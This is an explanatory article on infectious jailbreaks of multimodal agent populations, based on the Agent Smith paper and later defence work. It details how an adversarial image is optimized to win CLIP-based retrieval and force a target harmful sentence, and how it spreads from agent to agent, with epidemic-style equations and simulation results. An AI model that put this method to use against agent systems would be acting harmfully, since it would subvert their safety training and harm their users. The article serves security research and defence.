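# Infectious jailbreaks: how one adversarial image can spread through a population of multimodal AI agents

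## What is an infectious jailbreak?

An infectious jailbreak is an attack on a group of AI agents that talk to one another. The attacker puts one altered image into the memory of one agent. When that agent shows the image to a second agent in ordinary conversation, the second agent stores a copy and may show it to a third. Any agent that holds a copy is liable to produce harmful text that its safety training should have prevented. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea and reported that one such image could reach almost all of a million simulated agents in about thirty rounds of conversation.

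The attack combines two previously separate lines of research, one on images that override a model's safety training and the other on populations of agents that pass information to one another by chatting.

### The agents

A multimodal agent is a program built on a model that reads both text and images. It has a memory and can converse or act. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes how open-source multimodal models usually work. A vision encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, another component converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the picture and words together. A picture can therefore steer what the model writes, much as text can.

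Each agent in the work of Gu and colleagues has four parts: a model, a chat history, an album and a retrieval module.

The model takes in text, with or without an image, and returns text. In most of the experiments, every agent runs LLaVA-1.5, a freely available model. The agents differ in the short role description that the program adds to the model's input. Many of the traits come from a dataset of villagers in the video game *Animal Crossing*, so the population includes characters such as Xar, a snooty frog interested in nature.

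The chat history stores the agent's most recent question-and-answer exchanges, and the album stores recent images. Both have a fixed length, written |H| for the history (three by default) and |B| for the album (ten by default). Each agent starts with its own random selection of images, such as a pop-up toaster, a study chair or a kitchen island. When a new image enters a full album, the oldest one drops out.

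The retrieval module picks an image from the album when the agent needs one to talk about. First the agent's model writes a plan, a sentence or more about which image to select. A text encoder converts the plan into a vector (a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow), and an image encoder does the same for every image in the album. All the arrows have length one. Retrieval means choosing the image whose arrow points most nearly in the same direction as the plan's. With P for the plan and B for the album, the chosen image is

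V = argmax over images in B of Enc_text(P) · Enc_image(V),

where the dot stands for the inner product of the two vectors. Both encoders come from CLIP, a model whose training places pictures close to the captions that fit them. In one harmless exchange, an agent in the role of a snooty mouse wrote that it would like to select the "zen cushion", and the module returned a picture of a colourful cushion.

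This calculation does not check whether an image is safe or makes sense. An image whose vector was close to that of every plan an agent might write would be selected every time. Ordinary photographs do not have such vectors, but an attacker can construct an image that nearly does.

These agents also differ from a plain chatbot in having memory. A harmful image that a user shows to a chatbot affects only that conversation, but an agent that saves the image in its album can retrieve it round after round until newer images replace it.

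### Jailbreaks and adversarial images

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly by giving them examples of good responses and by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that this training aims to prevent. The word comes from computer security, where people "jailbroke" locked iOS devices to install unauthorised software (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*). The first chatbot jailbreaks were prompts that people wrote by hand. For instance, some users told ChatGPT that they studied the harms of language models and needed examples of what a model should not say.

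An adversarial image is one that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model responds as the attacker wants. The attacker calculates the changes using the model's gradient, a set of numbers that show how a tiny change in each colour value of the picture would affect the probability of the desired response. The attacker shifts every value a little in the direction that raises this probability, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, while keeping the total change small. This requires access to the model's internal parameters ("white-box" access) or to a similar model that can stand in for it.

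In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado, which the captioning model BLIP-2 described correctly. After they added changes too faint for a person to notice, BLIP-2 described the picture as a pencil drawing of a sports car. They also showed that an attacker often doesn't need the target model's parameters, because an image computed on public encoders such as CLIP can then be used against other models.

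Adversarial text is harder to find than an adversarial image because words can't be changed in small steps the way colour values can. When Qi and colleagues tried both attacks on the same model, the text search took roughly twelve times as much computation as the image search.

They computed the image from only 66 derogatory sentences, to make the model more likely to write those sentences. More surprisingly, the image also led the model to comply with harmful instructions on quite different subjects, which it would normally refuse. An infectious image needs similar robustness because it has to work in conversations the attacker never sees, between agents with different roles and histories.

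The infectious image of Gu and colleagues has a narrower task than the image of Qi and colleagues, which opens a model to many kinds of harmful request. It makes agents write one particular harmful sentence, which the attacker has chosen in advance. To make sure that this counted as a jailbreak, Gu and colleagues first tested LLaVA-1.5 on 574 harmful strings from AdvBench, a standard collection. The smaller version of the model violated its alignment on only 28 of them, and the researchers took their targets from the strings that the model had handled safely. They also used harmful function calls as targets. These are structured text that other software reads as commands, so the attack can cause harm beyond offensive text.

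The underlying weakness persists in models newer than those of 2023. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) report in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* that a single computed image overrode the safeguards of some models on up to 93% of attempts. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes such models, including closed commercial ones, as inherently vulnerable to adversarial images.

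### From one agent to a whole population

All the attacks so far target one model at a time, so an attacker who wanted to jailbreak a population would have to reach each agent separately. At one agent per round of conversation, a million agents would take at least a million rounds. Because albums drop their oldest images, the first agents attacked would also recover long before the attacker reached the last ones.

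In an infectious jailbreak, the attacker computes one adversarial image, and the agents then spread it without further action by the attacker. When one agent asks another about an image from its own album, the second agent stores that image. The attacker's work therefore does not grow with the number of agents, and the number of rounds needed to spread the image grows much more slowly than the population.

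An infectious jailbreak image needs two separate properties, which *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on defence, calls contagiousness and pathogenicity. Contagiousness is the ability to spread from one agent to another, which requires the image to be retrieved repeatedly ahead of the other images in the album. Pathogenicity is the ability to make an agent that holds the image produce the harmful output. Without contagiousness, the image would be an ordinary jailbreak. An image could also spread without being pathogenic and do little harm, which is roughly the principle behind the cure in *Cowpox*.

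Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the first agent, which they call "Patient Zero", including its model, retrieval encoders and memory, but no access to any other agent. Someone who hosts one agent in an open network would be in that position. The assumption is stronger than it sounds, because when all the agents run the same model and encoders, as in most of these experiments, an attacker who knows everything about one agent knows almost everything about the rest.

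*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) had already shown harmless information spreading through a population of agents. The researchers built Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents with memories, daily plans and conversations, and gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the agents passed the invitation to one another, and five turned up at the right café at the right time. Gu and colleagues cite this result in their survey of earlier work. News in Smallville could stop spreading whenever an agent forgot it or didn't mention it. An attacker has an advantage because agents pass on a copy of the image itself, which is designed so that the retrieval module will keep selecting it from their albums.

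The term has since widened to include malicious text prompts that spread between agents, as in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026). Only the image version has a worked-out mathematical theory and large-scale simulations.

### Carriers and infected agents

Gu and colleagues adopt a distinction from models of disease, between people who carry a virus and people who show symptoms. A carrier is an agent with the infectious image in its album. An infected agent is a carrier that also asks a harmful question or gives a harmful answer, depending on its role in that round.

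They write c_t for the share of agents that are carriers at round t, and p_t for the share that are infected. A carrier shows harmful output in a given round with probability α, so

p_t = α c_t.

If 800 of 1,000 agents carry the image and α is 0.9, then c_t is 0.8, and about 720 agents (p_t = 0.72) will produce harmful output in that round. The other 80 carriers produce no harmful output in that round but can still pass the image on. The formula treats α as constant and independent of how an agent got the image. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification, since the chance of harmful output may change from round to round as conversations develop.

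A perfect image would have an α of 1. Real images have a lower α, sometimes much lower, because the retrieval module may pick a different picture or the model may write something other than the target sentence. In a few trials where Gu and colleagues allowed only very small changes to the picture, the image spread quickly through the albums, but few agents produced the harmful sentence. An observer who looked only at the agents' output would have thought the attack had failed, even though most of the agents were carrying the image.

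An agent counts as infected only if its output matches the target sentence exactly. Many of the carriers not counted in those trials had written something close to the target or had added irrelevant words to it, so the reported infection rates may understate how much harmful text the agents produced.

Later papers use these words differently. In their equation for the spread, Wu and colleagues use "infected" for what Gu and colleagues call a carrier. Ma and colleagues also describe an infected state without distinguishing infected agents from carriers. The same infection percentage can therefore mean different things in different papers.

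### Origin and headline claim

Xiangming Gu, Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and five co-authors from Sea AI Lab, the National University of Singapore and Singapore Management University released *Agent Smith* in February 2024. Pang led the project and had worked with two of the co-authors, Chao Du and Min Lin, on the study with the avocado armchair. The paper appeared that summer in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Its title refers to the character in *The Matrix* who turns other people into copies of himself, and in their conference slides Gu and colleagues ask whether an attacker could jailbreak a multi-agent system the same way. Wu and colleagues credit them with the first infectious jailbreak against such systems.

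Gu and colleagues simulated agents that pair off at random to chat, a set-up they call a proof of concept. They claim that feeding one adversarial image into the memory of any randomly chosen agent will infect almost all the agents exponentially fast, with no further action by the attacker. In their largest simulation, nearly all of the million agents had produced the harmful output after 27 to 31 rounds, although that run began with copies of the image in 1,024 agents' memories to save computation. They also derived a condition under which the infection must die out, but left open how to build a practical defence that meets it. Later groups have proposed defences.

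## How does one image pass from agent to agent?

The simulations of Gu and colleagues run in rounds of chats. In each round, the program randomly splits the N agents into N/2 questioners and N/2 answerers, then pairs each questioner with one answerer. Each agent has one chat per round, so a million agents hold 500,000 chats at the same time. The program draws new groups and pairs every round, so an agent that asks in one round may answer in the next, almost certainly with a different partner.

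### One chat, step by step

In one of the harmless chats in the appendix to Gu and colleagues' paper, Arvene, a lion with an interest in music, questions Omarquy, a lazy deer. The model behind Arvene first receives only text: a role description, the chat history (still empty), the names of the ten pictures in the album and an instruction to select one. It writes a plan saying that Arvene would like to select the "hanging terrarium". The retrieval module compares this plan with the ten pictures and returns the picture of the terrarium. The model then receives the picture as well and writes a question about the plant in the hanging planter. The program sends the picture and the question to Omarquy, whose model answers that it is a small potted plant with green leaves.

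In symbols, let H_Q and B_Q be the questioner's chat history and album, and H_A the answerer's chat history. M stands for the model, together with the role description and instructions of the agent that is using it, and R for the retrieval module. The chat then has four steps:

P = M(H_Q), the plan;

V = R(P, B_Q), the image;

q = M(H_Q, V), the question;

a = M(H_A, q, V), the answer.

After the chat, the program adds the text of the question and answer to both agents' histories, but it adds the image only to the answerer's album. The questioner keeps its copy, so after one conversation about the terrarium both Arvene and Omarquy have the picture.

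Only the answerer stores anything new, so an image can pass only from questioner to answerer. A carrier that is answering cannot pass on the infectious image in that round. Gu and colleagues chose this rule to make the attacker's task harder, and it puts a factor of one half into their equations for the spread.

The rule also means that an agent's album changes only in rounds when the agent answers. Each new picture replaces the oldest one, so a picture added to an album of ten stays until the agent has answered ten more times, which takes about twenty rounds on average. It stays that long regardless of how often it is used.

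In the third step, the model writes its question from only the history and the retrieved image, without the plan P. If the retrieval module returns an image quite different from what the plan described, the model therefore cannot compare the two.

### How retrieval picks the image

Each step of CLIP's training takes a batch of n pictures with their n captions and scores every picture against every caption, for n × n scores in total. Training raises the n scores of the matching pairs and lowers the rest. After enough training, the text "a photo of a cat" and a real photo of a cat have nearly the same vector (*Generative Models*, 2026).

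The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length one, it equals the inner product in the retrieval rule.

The retrieval module returns the picture with the highest of these scores, however small its lead. Suppose a plan involves the zen cushion, and the cushion scores 0.25, a toaster 0.17 and the infectious image 0.26. The module returns the infectious image. There is no minimum score, so an attacker's image only has to fit each plan slightly better than the other nine pictures in the album do.

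### Mary becomes a carrier

Wu and colleagues used the same kind of simulation to test their cure, and their appendix shows how one agent's memory changes during an infection. The agent plays Mary, a peppy mouse whose hobby is fashion. In round 0, Mary asks another agent about a pink fountain, and in round 1, she answers a question about a bamboo plant.

In round 2, Mary answers Ronnie, whose album holds the attacker's image. Ronnie's retrieval module picks that image, and Ronnie's model writes the attacker's harmful sentence instead of a question. Mary's model replies with the same sentence. Both agents add the exchange to their histories, and the image replaces the oldest picture in Mary's album. In the figures of Wu and colleagues, the album list shows the image as "epoch:9", apparently a name left over from the attacker's computation, alongside entries such as a freezer, a barbell and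 a toy centipede.

In round 3, Mary answers again, and an agent called Donny sends a picture of a tea set. Mary replies with a harmless description of cups on a wooden tray. Mary already carries the infectious image, and the harmful exchange from the previous round is still in the chat history, but this chat used a different image, from Donny's album. In this one case, the harmful text in the history did not set off more harmful text by itself.

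In round 4, Mary becomes a questioner. Since the start, Mary's album has lost its three oldest pictures and gained a bamboo decoration, the infectious image and the tea set. The retrieval module scores all ten pictures against Mary's plan, and the infectious image scores slightly higher than the harmless picture that the module should have returned. Two rounds after receiving the image, Mary has become what Wu and colleagues call a spreader. Mary stays infected until a cure image arrives in round 25.

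The margin here is small, although elsewhere in their paper Wu and colleagues describe the infectious image as scoring significantly higher than every other picture. A single case can't show which is more typical, but it does show that a narrow win is enough to spread the image. This also gives a defender an opening, because the defender's own image would only have to score slightly higher than the infectious one.

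### The three conditions for a perfect image

Gu and colleagues write down what an ideal infectious image would have to do. Call the image V*, and let q_harm and a_harm be the harmful question and answer that the attacker has chosen. For any pair of agents, three conditions should hold:

1. For every plan P, if V* is in B_Q, then R(P, B_Q) = V*. Whatever the questioner plans, the module retrieves the infectious image.

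2. For every history H_Q, M(H_Q, V*) = q_harm. Whatever the questioner has talked about before, it asks the harmful question.

3. For every history H_A, M(H_A, q_harm, V*) = a_harm. Whatever the answerer has talked about before, it gives the harmful answer.

In the experiments q_harm and a_harm are the same sentence, which is why Mary's reply repeated Ronnie's "question" word for word.

The first condition determines β, the chance that a questioner with V* in its album passes the image to a clean answerer. Under this condition, the module retrieves V*, and the chat's rules require the answerer to store whatever the questioner sends. The questioner therefore passes on the image every time, whatever the agents say about it, so β = 1.

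Conditions 2 and 3 determine α, the chance that a carrier shows harmful output in a given round. Once the module has retrieved the image, the questioner always asks the harmful question and the answerer always gives the harmful answer, so Gu and colleagues conclude that α = 1.

The formula p_t = αc_t works for the population as a whole, though it seems to fail for Mary in round 3. A carrier that answers a clean questioner gives a normal answer even if the image is perfect. Clean agents that answer a carrier make up for this, because they produce harmful output in the same round in which they receive the image. Suppose a share c_t of a large population of N agents carry a perfect image. About c_t × N/2 of the chats then have a carrying questioner, and each of those chats contains one harmful question and one harmful answer. About c_t × N agents therefore produce harmful output, which matches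 the formula when α is 1. It is safest to read α as an average over the population, not as a fact about each carrier in each round.

### Where real images fall short

No image computed so far meets the three conditions for every plan and history, so in practice α and β are below 1. Gu and colleagues measured β as the share of cases in which a carrying questioner's module retrieved the infectious image. For questioners, they calculated α by multiplying β by the share of those cases in which the model then wrote the exact harmful sentence. If retrieval succeeds 95% of the time and the sentence follows 90% of the time, β is 0.95 and α is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. They calculated α for answerers the same way, counting only chats in which the questioner had sent the infectious image.

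A retrieval failure lowers both α and β, while a failure to produce the sentence lowers only α. Failures to produce the sentence caused most of the problems. In the successful runs, α and β were both high once there were enough carriers to measure them reliably. Ma and colleagues, who repeated the attack on 128 agents, also found that β rose quickly to nearly 1 when nothing opposed the attack.

A low α explains why trials failed when the attacker made only very small changes to the picture. The infection grew very slowly in one run, collapsed suddenly in another and stayed low throughout in a third, although β remained high in all three. Gu and colleagues suspect that the agents' chat histories changed as they kept talking, until they were too different from those the attacker had prepared the image for.

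α is the more fragile number, probably because Conditions 2 and 3 require one particular sentence, word for word. Condition 1 only requires the image to be more similar to a plan than the nine other pictures are, so the image can lose some similarity and still meet it.

### Preparing one image for many conversations

An attacker can test an image against a large sample of conversations, though not every possible one. Gu and colleagues let 64 agents chat for 32 rounds without any attack, producing 1,024 harmless conversations with their plans, histories and questions. They used half of these conversations to compute the infectious image and the other half to check it.

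The attacker optimizes the image for three objectives, one for each condition. The first is the average similarity between the image and the recorded plans. The second is the probability that the model writes the harmful sentence when it sees the image together with a recorded questioner's history. The third is the same probability for an answerer, given a recorded history and the question that went with it. The attacker combines all three into one total and adjusts the image in small steps to increase that total, as in earlier work on adversarial images. Here, though, each adjustment has to help across many conversations, so a change that works in only one gains little.

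For retrieval, one can say exactly what the average rewards. If p_1, …, p_m are the vectors of the recorded plans and v is the vector of the image, then

(p_1·v + … + p_m·v) / m = p̄·v,

where p̄ is the average of the plan vectors. The best possible image vector therefore points in the direction of p̄, which represents what the plans have in common.

The agents' plans share much of their wording. Arvene's plan is a full sentence that mentions the role description, the chat history and the wish to select an image from the album, and only the last few words concern a terrarium. Another agent's plan might differ in little more than the name of the picture. An ordinary photo of a terrarium matches the few words about a terrarium, while an infectious image can match the wording that nearly all the plans share. This helps to explain how it can be chosen even though the ordinary image that best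 matches the plan is different each time.

More varied plans should then make the attack harder. Gu and colleagues found that the attack spread somewhat more slowly when they told the agents to stay in character and explain their choices, which made the text longer and more varied. This supports the idea only indirectly, because varied conversations also make it harder to produce the exact harmful sentence.

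An average similarity score can hide a few plans that match the image poorly, and in those chats the image may stay in the album. Gu and colleagues therefore also checked the lowest similarity score across the conversations they had set aside. Among versions of the image that produced the harmful sentence reliably enough, they kept the one whose lowest score was highest.

The third objective differs slightly from the third condition. The condition concerns an answerer that has just received the harmful question, but every question in the recorded chats is harmless, so the attacker trains the image to draw the harmful answer from an agent that has been asked about, say, a potted plant. Gu and colleagues report that the image also works with the harmful question, although the sample contained no such question. The broader objective helps the attacker because the answerer may still give the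 harmful reply if the questioner sends the image but asks something harmless.

One picture can serve three purposes at once partly because it contains so many adjustable numbers. Gu and colleagues used images of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes more than 300,000 numbers.

### Changing every pixel or only the border

The attacker starts with an ordinary picture and has to limit the changes to keep it looking ordinary. Gu and colleagues tried two kinds of limit.

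A pixel attack may change every pixel, but only slightly. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and in one of the main tests no value could move by more than 8. The changes add faint noise across the whole picture that a person is unlikely to notice.

A border attack changes only a thin frame around the edge of the picture, where the attacker can choose any colours. A frame six pixels wide takes up about 7% of a picture of this size but still contains more than 20,000 colour values.

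Gu and colleagues present both limits as ways to keep the changes imperceptible to people. This is more plausible for the pixel attack, since a frame of arbitrary colours can be visible to anyone who looks at the edge of the picture, even with the scene inside intact. The frame's visibility makes no difference in these simulations, because no person inspects the albums and the retrieval module does not check for suspicious frames. Both kinds of image spread through the population at similar speeds.

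The size of the permitted change matters more than its kind. A wider frame or a larger shift in colour makes it easier for the attacker to satisfy all three objectives. The three failed runs described above all used a frame only four pixels wide.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs the parameters of the agents' model to work out how a change in the picture affects the harmful sentence. Working out how the change affects retrieval requires the parameters of the image encoder, and a text encoder to turn plans into vectors. The attacker must also be able to write to one agent's memory, since the image has to be in an album before the first chat. Ma and colleagues consider such access to a single agent "readily achievable in practical deployments". The first two requirements are easy to meet for the systems in these experiments, because anyone can download LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP.

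The attacker also needs sample conversations. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might struggle to collect many, and tested images computed from smaller samples. These generally spread less well, but some still infected a large share of the agents. An attacker with the right model could also generate the conversations privately by running a small population of agents, as the researchers did.

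This works best if the private population resembles the real one. Gu and colleagues tested their image on new agents, whose characters and albums had not been used to compute it. However, they built both the old and new agents from the same collections of character traits and pictures. The new conversations were therefore similar to the old ones, and the tests provide less evidence about agents that do entirely different work.

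## How fast does the infection spread, and why?

With a perfect image, the number of carriers grows by half each round until the image is common. Starting from one carrier, 34 rounds of this growth would produce nearly a million, so the image needs only a few dozen rounds to spread through a population of that size. Gu and colleagues derive this growth from the chat rules.

### From the chat rules to an equation

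Take N agents, of whom a share c_t carry the image at the start of round t. The round consists of N/2 chats. A chat creates a new carrier only if the questioner has the image, the answerer does not, and the retrieval module picks it. Under random pairing, the chances of these three things are c_t, 1 − c_t and β. The expected number of new carriers is therefore

(N/2) × β c_t (1 − c_t),

which is a share of β c_t (1 − c_t)/2 of the whole population. In the same round, each existing carrier has a chance γ of losing the image. Putting the gains and losses together gives

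c_{t+1} = (1 − γ) c_t + β c_t (1 − c_t)/2.

An equation like this, which gives the next round's value from the current one, is called a recurrence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 agents carry the image, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. Of the 500 chats, about 80 pair a questioner that carries the image with an answerer that doesn't, and 64 of those pass it on. In the same round, 20 of the 200 carriers lose the image. The next round starts with 200 + 64 − 20 = 244 carriers.

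While carriers are rare, almost every answerer is clean, so 1 − c_t is close to 1 and the number of carriers multiplies by about 1 + β/2 − γ per round. If the image always infects and no agent ever loses it (β = 1, γ = 0), the factor is 1.5 rather than 2, because half the carriers in any round are answering and can't pass the image on.

Later, more and more carriers send the image to agents that already have it, and those chats create no new carriers. The number of new carriers per round peaks when half the agents are carriers, at which point a perfect image reaches another 12.5% of the population in one round.

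### The S-shaped curve

The recurrence has no simple formula for c_t, so one has to work through it round by round. To get a formula, Gu and colleagues replace it with a differential equation, which treats time as flowing smoothly instead of in rounds:

dc/dt = β c (1 − c)/2 − γ c.

Write r for β/2 − γ, the net growth rate at the start, and K for 1 − 2γ/β. When β is greater than 2γ, the solution is

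c_t = K / (1 + (K/c_0 − 1) e^(−rt)),

where c_0 is the share of carriers at the start. This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S: slow at first in absolute terms, then steep, then flat as it approaches K. (When β is 2γ or less, the share of carriers falls to zero instead.)

K is the share of carriers at which gains and losses balance. With Gu and colleagues' default values of α = 0.95, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, K = 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. When three-quarters of the agents carry the image, 7.5% of the population become carriers each round (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.25/2) and 7.5% lose the image (0.1 × 0.75), so the share of carriers stays constant. Since 95% of carriers show harmful output in any round, the share of infected agents levels off at 0.95 × 0.75 = 71.25%.

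The share of agents carrying the image moves towards 75%, whether one agent starts with it or all of them do. Individual agents keep gaining and losing the image.

Epidemiologists have long used the same equation for diseases that leave no immunity. They call it the SIS model (susceptible-infected-susceptible) because people who recover can immediately catch the disease again. *Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009) distinguishes it from the SIR model, in which people who recover stay immune. An agent whose album has dropped the infectious image has no immunity either, so the next carrier that questions it can infect it again. The equation usually has one rate for infection and one for recovery, as in *Temporally Local Maximum Likelihood with Application to SIS Model* (2021). In the chat simulation, these rates are β/2 and γ.

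The basic reproduction ratio R_0 summarizes how an infection spreads in the SIS model. *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (2013) defines it as the average number of individuals that one case infects in a large population of susceptible individuals. A carrier passes the image to β/2 agents per round and keeps it for 1/γ rounds on average, so R_0 = β/(2γ). With the default values, each carrier produces an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 new carriers. The long-run level K equals 1 − 1/R_0.

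Gu and colleagues found that their curves matched a simulation of 16,384 agents. They chose the values of α, β and γ themselves, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether agents running real models follow the equation.

### Why a much larger population takes only slightly longer

Suppose the attacker starts with one agent, so that c_0 = 1/N, and wants to reach a share c_T of carriers. Solving the logistic formula for time gives the result of Gu and colleagues,

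T = 2/(β − 2γ) × [ log N + log( c_T (β − 2γ) / (β − 2γ − c_T β) ) ],

where log is the natural logarithm. The population size appears only in log N. The second term depends on how far the attacker wants the infection to go, and the factor in front depends on how quickly the image spreads.

The logarithm comes from repeated multiplication. If carriers multiply by a fixed factor each round, a population a thousand times larger needs only the extra rounds it takes carriers to multiply by a thousand. In Gu and colleagues' example of a perfect image with no losses, the factor in front of the logarithm is 2, so each thousandfold increase in population, such as from a million agents to a billion, adds 2 × ln 1,000, or about 14 rounds.

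A weaker image still spreads in logarithmic time, but it needs more rounds. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the factor in front of the logarithm rises from 2 to 3.3, and the same thousandfold increase takes about 23 rounds.

Computer scientists know this pattern from rumour spreading, in which the members of a network distribute information by contacting one another at random. In *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited*, Doerr and Kostrygin (2023) consider processes that run in rounds, where every member is equally likely to meet every other and nobody forgets the rumour. They prove that if the number of informed members initially grows by a factor of 1 + g per round, a fixed fraction of n members will know the rumour after log n / log(1 + g) rounds on average, give or take a constant. For a perfect image, g is one half, which gives about 34 rounds for a million agents, plus or minus a few.

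The analysis also shows why infecting almost all agents is much easier than infecting all of them. Near the end, nearly every questioner is a carrier, but a clean agent has only an even chance of being an answerer in any round. The number of clean agents therefore roughly halves each round. Infecting the last of a million agents takes about 20 more rounds, for a total of around 54.

### What the smooth curve gets wrong

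The differential equation is an approximation, and it predicts timing rather poorly for a fast-spreading image. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the number of carriers early on grows by a factor of 1.5 per round under the recurrence, but by e^0.5, or about 1.65, under the differential equation. The differential equation gives faster growth because it treats time as continuous, so an agent that receives the image starts passing it on immediately, and its recipients do the same, all within one round. Under the chat rules, a new carrier has to wait for the next round.

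A difference of 0.15 per round compounds over successive rounds. The figures below are calculated from both of Gu and colleagues' equations, assuming a perfect image and one initial carrier.

| | Differential equation | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth per round | × 1.65 | × 1.5 |
| Share of a million agents carrying at round 32 | 90% | 33% |
| Round in which 90% of a million carry the image | 32 | 38 |
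| Round in which 90% of a billion carry the image | 46 | 55 |
| Extra rounds from a million to a billion | 14 | 17 |

So the 14 extra rounds in the paper's example should be about 17. The growth is still logarithmic, since both columns rise by a fixed number of rounds for each thousandfold increase, but the formula for T underestimates how many rounds the attacker needs.

In *The limitations of discrete-time approaches to continuous-time contagion dynamics*, Fennell, Melnik and Gleeson (2016) warned against using coarse time steps to simulate diseases, which spread continuously. They found that discrete and continuous models start to diverge when the probability of an event in one step is around a tenth. A carrier of a perfect image has a one-in-two chance of passing it on in each round, far above that threshold. Because the agents chat in rounds, the recurrence describes the spread more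 accurately than the smooth curve does.

Setting gains equal to losses gives the same final infected share in both equations, K = 1 − 2γ/β, so the 71.25% in the worked example still holds. The equations also agree closely when the infection starts out large. With the paper's default settings, which include half the agents already carrying the image at the start, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. A test from that start would hardly reveal the problem, which builds up during the long rise from a single carrier.

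Under the chat rules, carriers can't multiply by more than 1.5 per round on average, which is too slow for their share to overshoot its long-run level and swing back. Recurrences of this type can oscillate or even become chaotic when the rates are high, as *Non-perturbative heterogeneous mean-field approach to epidemic spreading in complex networks* (2011) points out. Differential equations avoid this, which is a good reason to prefer continuous time, but they aren't needed for that purpose here.

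In later papers, Wu and colleagues use the differential equation, while Ma and colleagues keep the recurrence. Either is adequate for the general claim that time grows with log N, but the recurrence is better for predicting the round in which a given share of agents will carry the image.

### Luck in the first rounds

Both equations describe averages. Gu and colleagues justify this by noting that random variation in the share of new carriers becomes negligible when N is large. This holds in the middle of an outbreak. With a million agents, half of them carriers, a perfect image should gain about 125,000 new carriers in a round, and by their formula chance would typically shift that number by only about 300.

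At the start, however, a large N doesn't help, because the number of carriers is what matters, and there is only one. The recurrence gives 1.5 carriers after the first round and 2.25 after the second. In reality, with a perfect image, there are two carriers after the first round if the first carrier asks, and still one if it answers. After two rounds, there is a 25% chance that the image has not spread and a 12.5% chance that four agents have it.

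An imperfect image may also die out before it spreads widely. Britton notes that a disease outbreak starting from one case may never take off, by chance, even when each case infects more than one other on average. Early carriers rarely meet in a large population, so one can calculate the odds by treating them as separate branches of a family tree. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) shows that the probability of a small outbreak equals the probability that such a tree dies out.

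Let q be that probability for one carrier. After one round, the line has died out only if the original carrier's own copy and any copy it passed on both come to nothing. With the default values, the carrier loses its copy with probability 0.1 and passes one on with probability 0.4, so

q = (0.1 + 0.9q)(0.6 + 0.4q).

The solution below 1 is q = 1/6. With these values, about one in six attacks that start from a single agent would die out, although the differential equation predicts a steady rise to 75% every time.

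If the infection does take hold, chance in its first few steps still affects its timing later on. In *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, Morris, Maclean and Black (2023) simulated a disease that began with one case in a population of a million. The runs that took off had nearly the same shape but peaked at different times, because a slow start delayed everything that followed.

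Chance in the first few rounds should shift the timing of the whole outbreak. If the first carrier happens to answer, and so doesn't pass the image on, in each of its first three rounds (a one-in-eight chance), the outbreak runs three rounds behind one that started spreading immediately. Even with the best luck, the number of carriers can only double each round, because each carrier has one chat per round. An image therefore needs at least 20 rounds to spread from one agent to a million.

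Starting with more carriers removes most of this uncertainty. Gu and colleagues began their million-agent run with 1,024 copies of the adversarial image. This also skipped about 17 rounds of early growth, so the run's timing can't be compared directly with the single-carrier figures in the table.

### What the model takes for granted

The equations assume that the population is large, that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, and that α, β and γ stay constant.

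The exponential speed in the paper's title depends on who talks to whom as well as on the image. The simulations pair agents at random, which guarantees uniform mixing, but few real systems would work that way. Agents that talk mainly to their own team would keep sending the image to others that already have it, and the infection would reach other teams only through occasional outside contacts. Doerr and Kostrygin cite a drastic slowdown in networks where a few members have very many connections, as in many social networks. When informed members of such a network pass on a rumour by contacting random neighbours, which is the nearest equivalent of a questioner sending an image, the time needed grows as a power of the population size rather than as its logarithm.

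A constant β seems reasonable once there are many carriers, but a constant γ is harder to defend. It implies that a carrier is equally likely to lose the image in every round. But an album of ten drops an image only after ten more answers, so no agent can lose it during the first nine rounds of an attack. A perfect image would disappear with its first carrier only if that agent answered ten times before asking once, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. With a constant γ of 0.05, chosen to match the average stay of about twenty rounds, the family-tree calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 19 that the infection dies out early, so the equations greatly understate the danger from a single carrier.

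The equations also underestimate the long-run infection level. With β = 1 and γ = 0.05, K is 90%. But the equations ignore that a carrier answering another carrier receives a fresh copy, which goes to the back of the queue and restarts the count. Once the image is common, an agent loses it only by answering ten times in a row without receiving a copy. With a perfect image, this is impossible when every agent is a carrier, because every questioner sends the image. Under the chat rules, the long-run level for albums of ten should therefore be close to 100%. The plateau in the equations is more useful as an illustration of how recovery can limit an infection than as a forecast for these agents.

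## What did the simulations with up to a million agents show?

The images that Gu and colleagues tested in 2024 spread from one agent to nearly all of 256 agents within about 24 rounds. A run with about a million agents followed the recurrence almost exactly, but it began with the image in 1,024 albums.

### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments use 256 agents that run LLaVA-1.5 7B, the smaller of two versions of the model, with seven billion parameters. Each agent has an album of ten pictures and a chat history of three exchanges, which are the default lengths, and the attack starts from a single album.

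The model always writes the most probable next word, so the same picture, history and instructions produce the same text. Gu and colleagues also kept the model's usual opening instruction to give helpful, detailed and polite answers, to make the jailbreak harder.

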